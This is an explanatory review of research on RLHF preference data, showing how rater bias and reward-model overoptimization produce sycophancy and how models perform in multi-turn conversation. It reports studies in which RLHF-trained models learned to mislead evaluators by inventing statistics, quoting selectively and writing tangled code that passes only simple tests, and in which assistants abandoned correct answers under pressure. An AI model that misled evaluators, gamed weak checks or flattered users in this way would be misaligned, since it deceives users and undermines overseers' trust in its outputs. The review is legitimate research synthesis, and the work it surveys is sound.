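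In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. Language models labelled a larger set, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the automatic labels and tested it on the human ones. They then fetched unlabelled pairs similar to the test pairs, taking more where the reward model did badly, and repeated the process for eight rounds in all. If the reward model gave the human-preferred answer a probability $p$ above 0.5, they fetched $8(1-p)$ similar pairs, rounded up; otherwise they fetched eight. For example, they fetched one pair when $p$ was 0.9 and four when it was 0.6.

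The second stage was automated. The best reward model from the first stage checked the remaining pairs, and language models re-examined those where it disagreed with the existing label. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, filtered the pairs further. This left 26 million pairs.

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting reward model. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. In a test of the first round, automatic checking without human guidance raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3.

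Liu and colleagues also varied what they gave annotators to work with, which bears on raters' complaints about short deadlines and poor instructions. The reward model started at an average of 71.0.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, other AI models and a full checking protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

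The same annotators worked under all three conditions, on similar sets of pairs, and the gain was eight times as large with full support as with none. Under the protocol, annotators had to look up factual claims and have code run, and they could not leave the decision to a language model. The comparison is the most direct evidence in these experiments that the conditions under which people rate responses affect what a model learns from the ratings.

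The scores measure how well a reward model picks the better answer on benchmarks, and a better score does not guarantee a better assistant. Liu and colleagues found that gains on one popular benchmark often did not carry over to others. Their comparison of annotators also didn't hold cost constant. Looking up facts and testing code take longer than quickly choosing between two answers, so a developer with a fixed budget would still need to know how many quick labels the same wages could have bought.

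## Experiments on what approval by raters rewards

Raters who can't look things up must judge an answer partly by how it sounds. A reward model trained on their choices learns their mistakes as well as their good judgements, and reinforcement learning then magnifies both. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separate three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether people with limited time approve of it, and what score the reward model gives it. RLHF directly raises only the score, so approval and correctness rise only to the extent that the score tracks them.

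### How a small preference grows

Suppose a user asks an assistant to confirm that a contract must be in writing to be binding. One answer is a confident yes, which is wrong. The other is that many spoken agreements are binding, but some contracts, such as sales of land, usually must be in writing, and the rules vary by place.

Suppose 30% of raters spot the error, and they choose the right answer 95% of the time. The remaining 70% see two plausible answers and choose the confident one 80% of the time. The wrong answer then wins

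$$0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 57.5\%$$

of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gives it a reward lead of $\log(0.575/0.425) = 0.30$. The ideal solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $\exp(0.30/\beta)$, which is about 20 when $\beta = 0.1$. If the model gave the wrong answer 20% of the time before training, it gives it 84% of the time afterwards.

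| Raters who spot the error | Comparisons the wrong answer wins | Its reward lead | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 57.5% | 0.30 | 84% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 60% | 35% | −0.62 | Under 0.1% |

The same optimization that spreads the error in the top row almost removes it in the bottom one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. If a share $p$ of the starting model's answers has some unwanted property, ideal training changes that share by

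$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over answers with and without the property, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. The factor $p(1-p)$ protects a model that already knows better. If the model in the example had given the wrong answer only 0.1% of the time, the rewards in the top row would have raised that to just 2%. Real training stops well short of this ideal solution, so the formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

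### What raters overlook

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score 900 texts for overall quality and another group mark them for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the source material did.

The researchers then told language models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own more careful ones on 300 examples for each kind of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. That correlation alone proves little, since good answers may simply sound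 more confident, but the experiment with tone shows that confidence makes errors harder for crowdworkers to notice.

A general dislike of an answer can also affect how raters judge its facts. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers marked an answer as factually wrong more often when it answered a different question from the one shown, even though they were told to judge its facts independently of the question.

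Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers in each of 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, using 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model using only these features predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices on pairs it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features with the largest effects. Raters also favored truthfulness, so the preferences for agreement and truthfulness conflict mainly when the user is wrong.

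Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters, or several raters per answer. Averaging their ratings removes errors that raters make independently, but not those they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that common working conditions can bias a whole group in the same direction, in which case checks of agreement won't reveal the problem. For example, if a vendor gives all raters five minutes to read material that takes an hour, they may all miss the same mistake and so agree with each other.

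Checking facts has better experimental support, since it was part of the protocol that produced Liu and colleagues' most useful labels. But they tested only reward models, so the size of the benefit in conversation is unknown.

### How far to trust an AI judge

Replacing human raters with a model avoids the effects of tiredness and deadlines, but a model that labels consistently may still be a poor judge. The model that labelled the synthetic summaries for Banerjee and colleagues matched its own majority label 88.1% of the time on average, on a task where the researchers themselves often disagreed.

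Raw agreement between judges can mislead as well. On helpfulness, two of the researchers agreed on 80% of comparisons, while two AI judges, gpt-oss-20b and the newer Qwen3.8-27B, agreed on 84%. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

People scored higher on this measure, at 0.58 against 0.44 for the AI judges. From the AI figures, chance agreement works out to about 71%, probably because both judges preferred the same side in most comparisons. The human figure is uncertain because it comes from a small sample.

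### When the score rises and quality falls

Measuring what happens as training continues would take a huge number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of them. They then optimized answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

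The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues tested reinforcement learning and also best-of-$n$ selection, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. For best-of-$n$, the gold score followed

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The peak lies at $d = a/2b$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the best choice is about 1,400 answers, which gives a gold score of 1.25. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives only 1.16, although the proxy reports an improvement.

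Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. The KL penalty, the usual protection against over-optimization, did not raise the gold score achievable at a given distance from the starting model. It had the same effect as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might change this. The gold scores came from another model, so the experiment isolates the effect of an imperfect proxy but does not measure errors in people's judgements.

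DPO can over-optimize in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes DPO and related methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. The study also tested a correction for answer length, since a model can win comparisons by writing more. The correction changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the starting model, but didn't relieve over-optimization and may have made it worse. A model trained with such a correction can still find other easy ways to please a judge. Reflection's deduction for length was only one of several changes to Beam's training, so the judge's later agreement with human raters can't be attributed to that deduction alone.

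Work on newer models has made the limit more precise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable improvement grew roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It resembles the mathematics of picking the best of many random draws, where each additional draw is less likely to beat the current best.

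Increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from 1,000 to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the ceiling by 41% (a factor of $\sqrt{2}$). Letting the assistant move further from its starting point helps only until $K$ reaches about $\log M$. Beyond that, a developer risks training on the proxy's mistakes. More labels therefore help only slowly, and if the labels share a bias, adding more would not remove it.

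### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen and colleagues asked people to judge answers that a model wrote before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the model had answered a question about a long passage correctly. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

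For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, to imitate how the students checked code. RLHF barely changed correctness in any of the three cases.

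| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference. The model had learned to write tangled code that passed simple tests. One such program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, against 58.3% for the earlier model's program. On the reading task, the model invented statistics, quoted selectively and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

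A passage averaged about 5,000 tokens, so few people could have read it all within a three-minute limit. The results therefore apply best to raters under pressure, like those who described five-minute limits at Telus and Outlier. However, giving more time to the raters who supply training data may not be enough, because the people whose judgements trained the first reward model in the table had no time limit.

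Rewarding true correctness produced a model that gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. This is good evidence for RLVR where a reliable check exists, but the programming experiment shows that an automatic check can also fail. In that experiment, the model learned to mislead students because its reward relied on two easy tests that covered too little.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF.

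These findings come from models with 7 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024. Newer experiments on sycophancy mostly count changed answers or compare reward scores, which doesn't show whether current assistants convince people of more falsehoods. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) also criticize research on sycophancy for not examining how people perceive the answers.

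### Sycophancy as a trained tendency

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in 2023. All of them changed correct answers when users objected, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, the largest drop among the five. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to have written it.

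To test whether training rewarded agreement with false beliefs, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The comparisons were unusually difficult because the researchers had used another reward model to select each endorsement from 4,096 attempts, and the crowdworkers couldn't look anything up.

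Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the assistant flattered users' work and repeated their mistakes more often, but best-of-$n$ selection made it less likely to adopt their wrong answers. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so rewards could not be its only source.

Shapira and colleagues found the same mixture in public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the instruction-tuned version.

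They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share the misconception. They didn't test this, but the conjecture fits OpenAI's experience with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which used ratings from ChatGPT users.

When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored, the model selected fewer sycophantic answers, but it still did much worse than an ideal judge that always chooses the truthful answer. The principles in Constitutional AI might have helped less than one would expect, because human raters still judged helpfulness for Claude 2's reward model, and agreeing with a user is most likely to be rewarded in those judgments.

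Another remedy is to subtract points for agreeing with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing sycophancy:

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the contract example, this penalty comes to 0.30, which equals the wrong answer's lead. The model would still give the wrong answer 20% of the time, because the penalty keeps training from raising that rate but doesn't lower it. The researchers haven't trained a model with the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-$n$ selection. Both versions need a reliable way to detect agreement, and an assistant might learn to endorse a belief in ways the detector misses.

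### Where in training it appears

Rater bias explains part of sycophancy, but recent experiments also find sources that don't involve raters. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at successive stages of training. They placed a wrong suggestion either before a multiple-choice question or after the model had answered it.

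They measured how firmly a model held its answer by its lead, the logarithm of the ratio of that answer's probability to the suggested answer's. A suggestion that lowers the lead by 2 reverses the answer if the lead was 1, but not if it was 3. Post-training multiplied the lead by between 2 and 20, while in most of the models suggestions lowered it by at least as much as before. A post-trained model may therefore look more independent only because it is more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones.

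Base models already gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Much of the professor's influence was priming, since just mentioning that B was one of the options had at least half as much effect as attributing the answer B to a professor.

During a conversation, however, post-trained models gave in more often than base models. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while post-trained models abandoned between 6% and 52% of even the correct answers they had held most firmly. Naming a wrong answer had a larger effect. "I think the answer is B" changed 12–52% of post-trained models' correct answers when it came before the question, and 61–100% when it came as a reply.

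This habit was present after instruction tuning, before any preference learning. In Tülu 3 it was strongest at that stage and DPO reduced it, but in OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, it grew at every stage. Qwen2.5 Instruct resisted much better when its confidence in its answer was high, so post-training doesn't have to remove that resistance. The test covered only two turns and single-letter answers, and it provides no evidence about models that reason before they reply.

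Preference learning can make a model more sycophantic even when the preferences don't come from human raters, as it did with Olmo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the 7B Instruct version 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers with 11 objections. The model gave in 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% after DPO. The later RLVR stage left the rate about the same. Its automatic checks scored other tasks, so they did not penalize giving in.

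The increase came mainly from pairs that Ai2 had made by labelling Qwen3 32B's answer as better than Qwen3 0.6B's. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. A model trained only on these pairs gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the labels reduced this to 0.6%. Across 15 versions trained on pairs from different models, the logarithm of the ratio between the rates of the two models that wrote the answers explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Six other preference methods had much the same effect as DPO. Instruction tuning on only the preferred answers produced less than half the increase.

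Yet the examples looked harmless. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of these showed the assistant wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect, because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

Changing the teacher models limited sycophancy better than filtering did. Pairs drawn from 23 models and judged by GPT-4.1 produced less than half the increase in sycophancy. Tülu 3's original preference data, from a similar mixture of models, slightly reduced it, but replacing the answers in that data with ones from the two Qwen models more than doubled the sycophancy rate. Developers who buy synthetic pairs because they are cheap should therefore test the models that wrote them, since reading the pairs won't reveal the problem.

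### How far corrective training carries over

A developer can also train directly on examples of the behaviour it wants. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on synthetic examples of disagreeing with users' false statements. This reduced sycophancy on held-out prompts without harming general abilities. But held-out prompts often resemble the training examples, so a model might learn to keep its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" and still abandon it after a long, polite argument.

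Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic examined this wider problem in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older Claude models and a test of their behavior in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so the test alone would have made the training look successful.

Less direct training carried over better. When the researchers taught a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though the test had the model face dilemmas itself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. These results give some support to Anthropic's case for teaching reasons as well as rules. The experiments measured misbehaviour in dilemmas, so they don't show that the same training would stop an assistant from agreeing with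 a mistaken user.

Anthropic's more recent assessment is less hopeful. In the *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's summary of experience, not a controlled comparison, but it agrees with the failed audits in *Teaching Claude Why*. A developer that corrects sycophancy in one kind of exchange would need to test the assistant in quite different kinds before claiming a general correction.

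## Tests of competence in conversation

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it said the dialogue format let ChatGPT "answer followup questions, admit its mistakes, challenge incorrect premises, and reject inappropriate requests" (OpenAI, 2022). Researchers have since tested the first three abilities. OpenAI also acknowledged in the announcement that its models "usually guess what the user intended" when a request is ambiguous, although ideally they would ask for clarification.

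### Follow-ups

Some follow-ups are easy because the assistant can treat them almost separately from the first request, such as when a user asks for a recipe and then for a wine to go with it. A follow-up is harder when it changes the right answer to the first message.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues built a conversation test from existing benchmarks in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They took 600 instructions from six tasks, including writing Python functions, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. A language model cut each instruction into pieces, which the researchers checked and edited. The first piece gives the general aim, and each later piece adds one fact or condition.

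In one of the arithmetic problems, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt every hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the version split across five messages, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The next four messages mention his sister, the 20 an hour, the target of 60 and finally the melting. A model that answers after the fourth message will give three hours. After the fifth, it has to discard that answer and start again. It might instead adjust the old answer by calculating that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that replacing them takes another 72 minutes, for a total of 4.2 hours. This is wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra time.

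GPT-4o-mini plays the user. Each turn, it sees all the pieces and the conversation so far, picks the piece that fits best and rephrases it. A classifier sorts the assistant's reply into one of seven kinds, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempt at an answer. If the reply is an attempt, the system extracts and scores the answer. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or the user has no more pieces to reveal. The researchers did not warn the assistant that details would arrive gradually.

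Each model also received the original instruction in one message and, to check whether splitting it had lost information, all the pieces together as a list. Scores on the list averaged 95% of those on the original instructions, which suggests that lost information was not the main reason scores fell when the pieces were sent separately.

Laban and colleagues report that performance fell from about 90% with the full instruction to 65% when the user revealed it gradually. They tested 15 models, and all of them got worse. The study's best-known figure, a drop of 39%, is larger because it averages the relative losses on each task. GPT-4.1's scores show how this works:

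| Task | Full instruction | Pieces in one list | Pieces over several turns | Share of full score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 75% |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 49% |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 66% |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 52% |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 77% |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 50% |

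GPT-4.1 kept 62% of its score on average. That average gives equal weight to summaries, where the score fell 13 points, and Python functions, where it fell 24. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, GPT-4.1 fell from 94% to 63%.

The researchers ran every conversation ten times to separate what a model can do from how dependably it does it. They defined aptitude as the score at the 90th percentile of the runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it has the full instruction, but in only six when the details arrive gradually. Its aptitude is 100 in both cases, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Most of the measured loss came from unreliability, which rose by 112%, while aptitude fell by 16% on average. A user who gets a bad result may therefore well get a good one by starting again with everything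 in one message.

Judging by the transcripts, the models did worse in conversation because they answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions, built on their own mistaken attempts, and gave too much weight to the first and last messages. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their longer replies left more room for assumptions. Unreliability was still around 30 points when the randomness of generation was reduced to its minimum. Having the user repeat everything in a final message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well short of its 93.0 with full instructions.

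In a translation task added as a comparison, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well when the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time as when they received it whole. The earlier translations stayed valid as new sentences arrived, unlike the answer to the snowball problem, which became wrong once the user mentioned melting. ChatGPT's launch claim therefore holds much better for follow-ups that add a request than for those that revise one.

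### Whether the gap has narrowed

Laban's team later retested newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The 33% is a maximum in the article's headline but the new overall figure in its text, so the size of the improvement is a little uncertain.

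Li, Fu and colleagues ran the same benchmark on five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026). GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. They scored only the last answer and removed the deliberate randomness from generation, so these losses can't be compared directly with the original 25 points. It is fairer to compare models within the study, where Luna's loss was 29% smaller than that of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with full instructions but not the smallest loss, so a high score on single requests did not guarantee a small loss in conversation.

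The loss also appears in factual questions that require connecting several facts. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models, including Luna, and found that scores fell by 17% in relative terms when the question arrived in pieces. Letting the models search a collection of documents raised their scores, but they still lost 11.7% if each search used all the user's messages and 16.3% if it used only the latest. Some of this loss came from rewording the question, which made searches less accurate even before any conversation. Most of the ten models were small or medium-sized open ones, so the averages are a poor guide to how the best assistants perform.

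The gap has therefore narrowed but not closed. The evidence is most limited for the newest models, because none of these tests included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

### False premises

Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. One reason in its answer was that the socks might absorb some of the positive energy from the meditation. Ouyang and colleagues thought the model accepted the false premise because few of its training prompts contained one, so it had not learned to handle them.

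ChatGPT's launch page included a better answer to a similar question. Asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then described an imaginary visit. InstructGPT said that Columbus had been very excited to be there. Almost any user would spot that error, but a false premise does more harm when the user believes it.

Models do worse on tests whose false premises are harder to spot. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) contains 350 questions about quantum computing that rest on a false assumption, such as that Shor's algorithm solves all NP-complete problems, a large class of hard problems. It also contains 350 ordinary open-ended questions.

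| Model | False-premise questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.7% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 64.9% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.1% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 71.1% |

Each model did 13 to 17 points worse when it had to reject the question's assumption. The two sets contain different questions, so the difference doesn't measure gullibility alone, but it suggests that lack of knowledge is only part of the problem.

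Reasoning before answering helps a little. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) asked models about health, science and general knowledge, and varied how strongly each question presupposed a claim. Reasoning models were 2–11% more accurate than models without reasoning, but failed to challenge 26–42% of the false presuppositions. Their answers still depended on how strongly the user expressed the belief.

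Models may overlook false premises because they check mainly whether they have enough information to answer. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) compares unsupported premises that could help a model reach an answer with equally unsupported ones that could not. Models adopted only the useful ones. Missing information tended to trigger a check. If a question omits the length of a journey, a model may say that it can't calculate the travel time, but if the user supplies an unfounded distance, the model can complete the calculation without detecting a problem.

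Small models can reject most false premises. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model already in use on people's devices invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions on subjects such as nonexistent entities. Three comparable models from the Gemma, Llama and Ministral families did so about 26%, 13% and 7% of the time. The on-device model wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so it had room to become more cautious.

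### Admitting mistakes

A test of whether an assistant admits mistakes must challenge its right answers as well as its wrong ones, because otherwise an assistant that always apologizes would pass. Earlier experiments, including those by Sharma and colleagues, mostly found that assistants gave in too readily. Training on approval can strengthen this tendency.

Simple arithmetic shows how costly this can be. Suppose an assistant is right with probability $p$. When a user asks "Are you sure?", it abandons a share $a$ of its right answers and corrects a share $b$ of its wrong ones. Its accuracy becomes

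$$p\,(1-a) + (1-p)\,b$$

The challenge improves accuracy only if $b$ is more than $a\,p/(1-p)$. An assistant that is right 80% of the time and abandons 20% of its right answers must correct more than 80% of its mistakes to benefit. Olmo 3 7B abandoned 32% of its right answers in the tests by Blank and colleagues. At that rate, an assistant with 80% accuracy would become less accurate even if it corrected every mistake. The more accurate an assistant is, the fewer mistakes a challenge can fix and the more right answers it puts at risk. An earlier experiment that Laban and colleagues cite found that challenging models' answers lowered their performance.

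When nobody objects, models have the opposite fault and stick to their own mistakes. Li and colleagues took conversations from the multi-turn benchmark, replaced all the assistant's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its last answer again. Of 595 conversations that had ended in a wrong answer, 303 now ended in a right one, which suggests that the model's earlier replies had contributed to the errors. But 195 of the 1,329 conversations that had succeeded now failed. Overall, the success rate rose from 69% to 75%.

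Some wrong answers would have changed anyway, because a model doesn't always write the same thing twice. To allow for this, the researchers compared edited and unedited replays of 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, and the edited ones still did much better. Removing earlier replies helped with calls to software tools but hurt performance on Python code, perhaps because an earlier draft often contains code worth keeping.

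In another test, the researchers took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements made no difference, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved the result. The damaging replies did not cluster near the end, so a user would find it hard to know which one to object to.

### Asking for missing information

OpenAI's launch page shows ChatGPT asking a programmer what some faulty code was meant to do, but the same page says its models usually guess what users mean. A test must give models requests they can't fulfil without asking a question to find out which behaviour is more typical.

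In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) wrote 2,620 such openings with the help of GPT-4o-mini. In one, the user has heard about a big upcoming game and wants to know when it is. The simulated user means a Los Angeles Lakers basketball game but says so only if asked. The assistant must then choose from 48 functions for looking up information. Each conversation continues with two follow-up requests that depend on the earlier turns.

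Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the nine models, resolving 69.6% of individual requests, but it resolved all three requests in only 39.8% of conversations. It succeeded on 74.7% of the vague openings. Success there required both asking for clarification and choosing and using the right function, so a failure could have come from either. All nine models did worse on the follow-ups, but Gholami and colleagues caution against concluding that the conversation caused the drop. The model that judged success was given only the information retrieved for the current request, and may have marked down answers that correctly reused earlier results.

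The same judge also scored the quality of the dialogue, including factual consistency, relevance and economy. GPT-5.4-mini came first on this scale and second to last in resolving requests. It looked up little and wrote coherent answers that often failed to give users what they wanted. A rater who sees only the text of such a conversation could easily rate it highly.

### Training on single turns and training on conversations

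The way developers collect ratings could produce several of these failures. According to OpenAI, trainers wrote whole dialogues for ChatGPT, playing both the user and the assistant, but for the reward model they ranked alternative versions of a single message picked at random from a conversation. The benefit of a clarifying question appears only in the next message, which the rater never sees.

Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, and a rater with one of them in mind compares a reply that guesses with a reply that asks which meaning the user intended. If the rater prefers a correct guess to the question 90% of the time, and a wrong guess 40% of the time because it at least looks like an answer, the rater will choose the guess in 65% of comparisons, and training will make guessing more common. If raters judged how the conversation ended, they would choose the question far more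 often. Raters who see only single messages also can't penalize a premature answer for misleading the model three turns later.

Training data could have a similar effect. Most public post-training collections consist of single requests with complete answers, so they contain few examples of waiting or of dropping an earlier answer. Early ChatGPT was trained on demonstrations that included whole conversations and it still guessed, which suggests that adding dialogues isn't enough. But OpenAI mixed those conversations with the older InstructGPT data, so the effects of the demonstrations can't be separated from those of the ratings.

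*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of training data on Olmo 3 7B. A judge model compared the assistant's reply at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same request made on its own, so a win rate of 50% means the conversation did no harm. GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2% and GPT-5.2 47.6%. The instruction-tuned Olmo scored 30.1%, and further tuning on 10,000 synthetic conversations raised this to 42.9%. Adding the same number of conversations to the DPO stage raised the score from 35.0% to 41.2%.

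Instruction tuning on these conversations lowered scores for following precise instructions from 81.3 to 76.7 and for general knowledge from 66.7 to 61.4. With DPO, both scores stayed about the same. The experiment supports the view that a shortage of conversations in training does harm. But every user message in its test was a complete request, so the experiment doesn't show that such data would teach a model to wait for missing details.

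Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models for that in *Found in Conversation*. They split up arithmetic problems as Laban's team had done and trained on the results in two stages. They first instruction-tuned the models on conversations in which the assistant holds back its answer or asks for a missing detail until it has everything. This made the models too hesitant, much as Reflection's Beam had learned to ask needless questions.

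In the second stage, the model learned from itself. One copy saw all the pieces in a single message and acted as the teacher. The other saw them over several turns, with its own replies in between, and learned to match the teacher's token probabilities in the final answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results on arithmetic were:

| Training | Accuracy when details arrive gradually |
|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 44.7% |
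| Instruction tuning on conversations | 55.6% |
| Also self-teaching, with prewritten earlier replies | 60.0% |
| Also self-teaching, with the model's own earlier replies | 71.7% |

The released model scored 71.5% with all the pieces in one message, so the training closed the gap completely. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, it closed 75–100% of the gap. The models with at least 7 billion parameters kept most of their accuracy on single messages, while the smallest lost 7.6 points when it received the pieces as a list. Transferring the skill to database queries and software tools took at most six GPU-hours per model on Nvidia A100 chips, beyond the original training.

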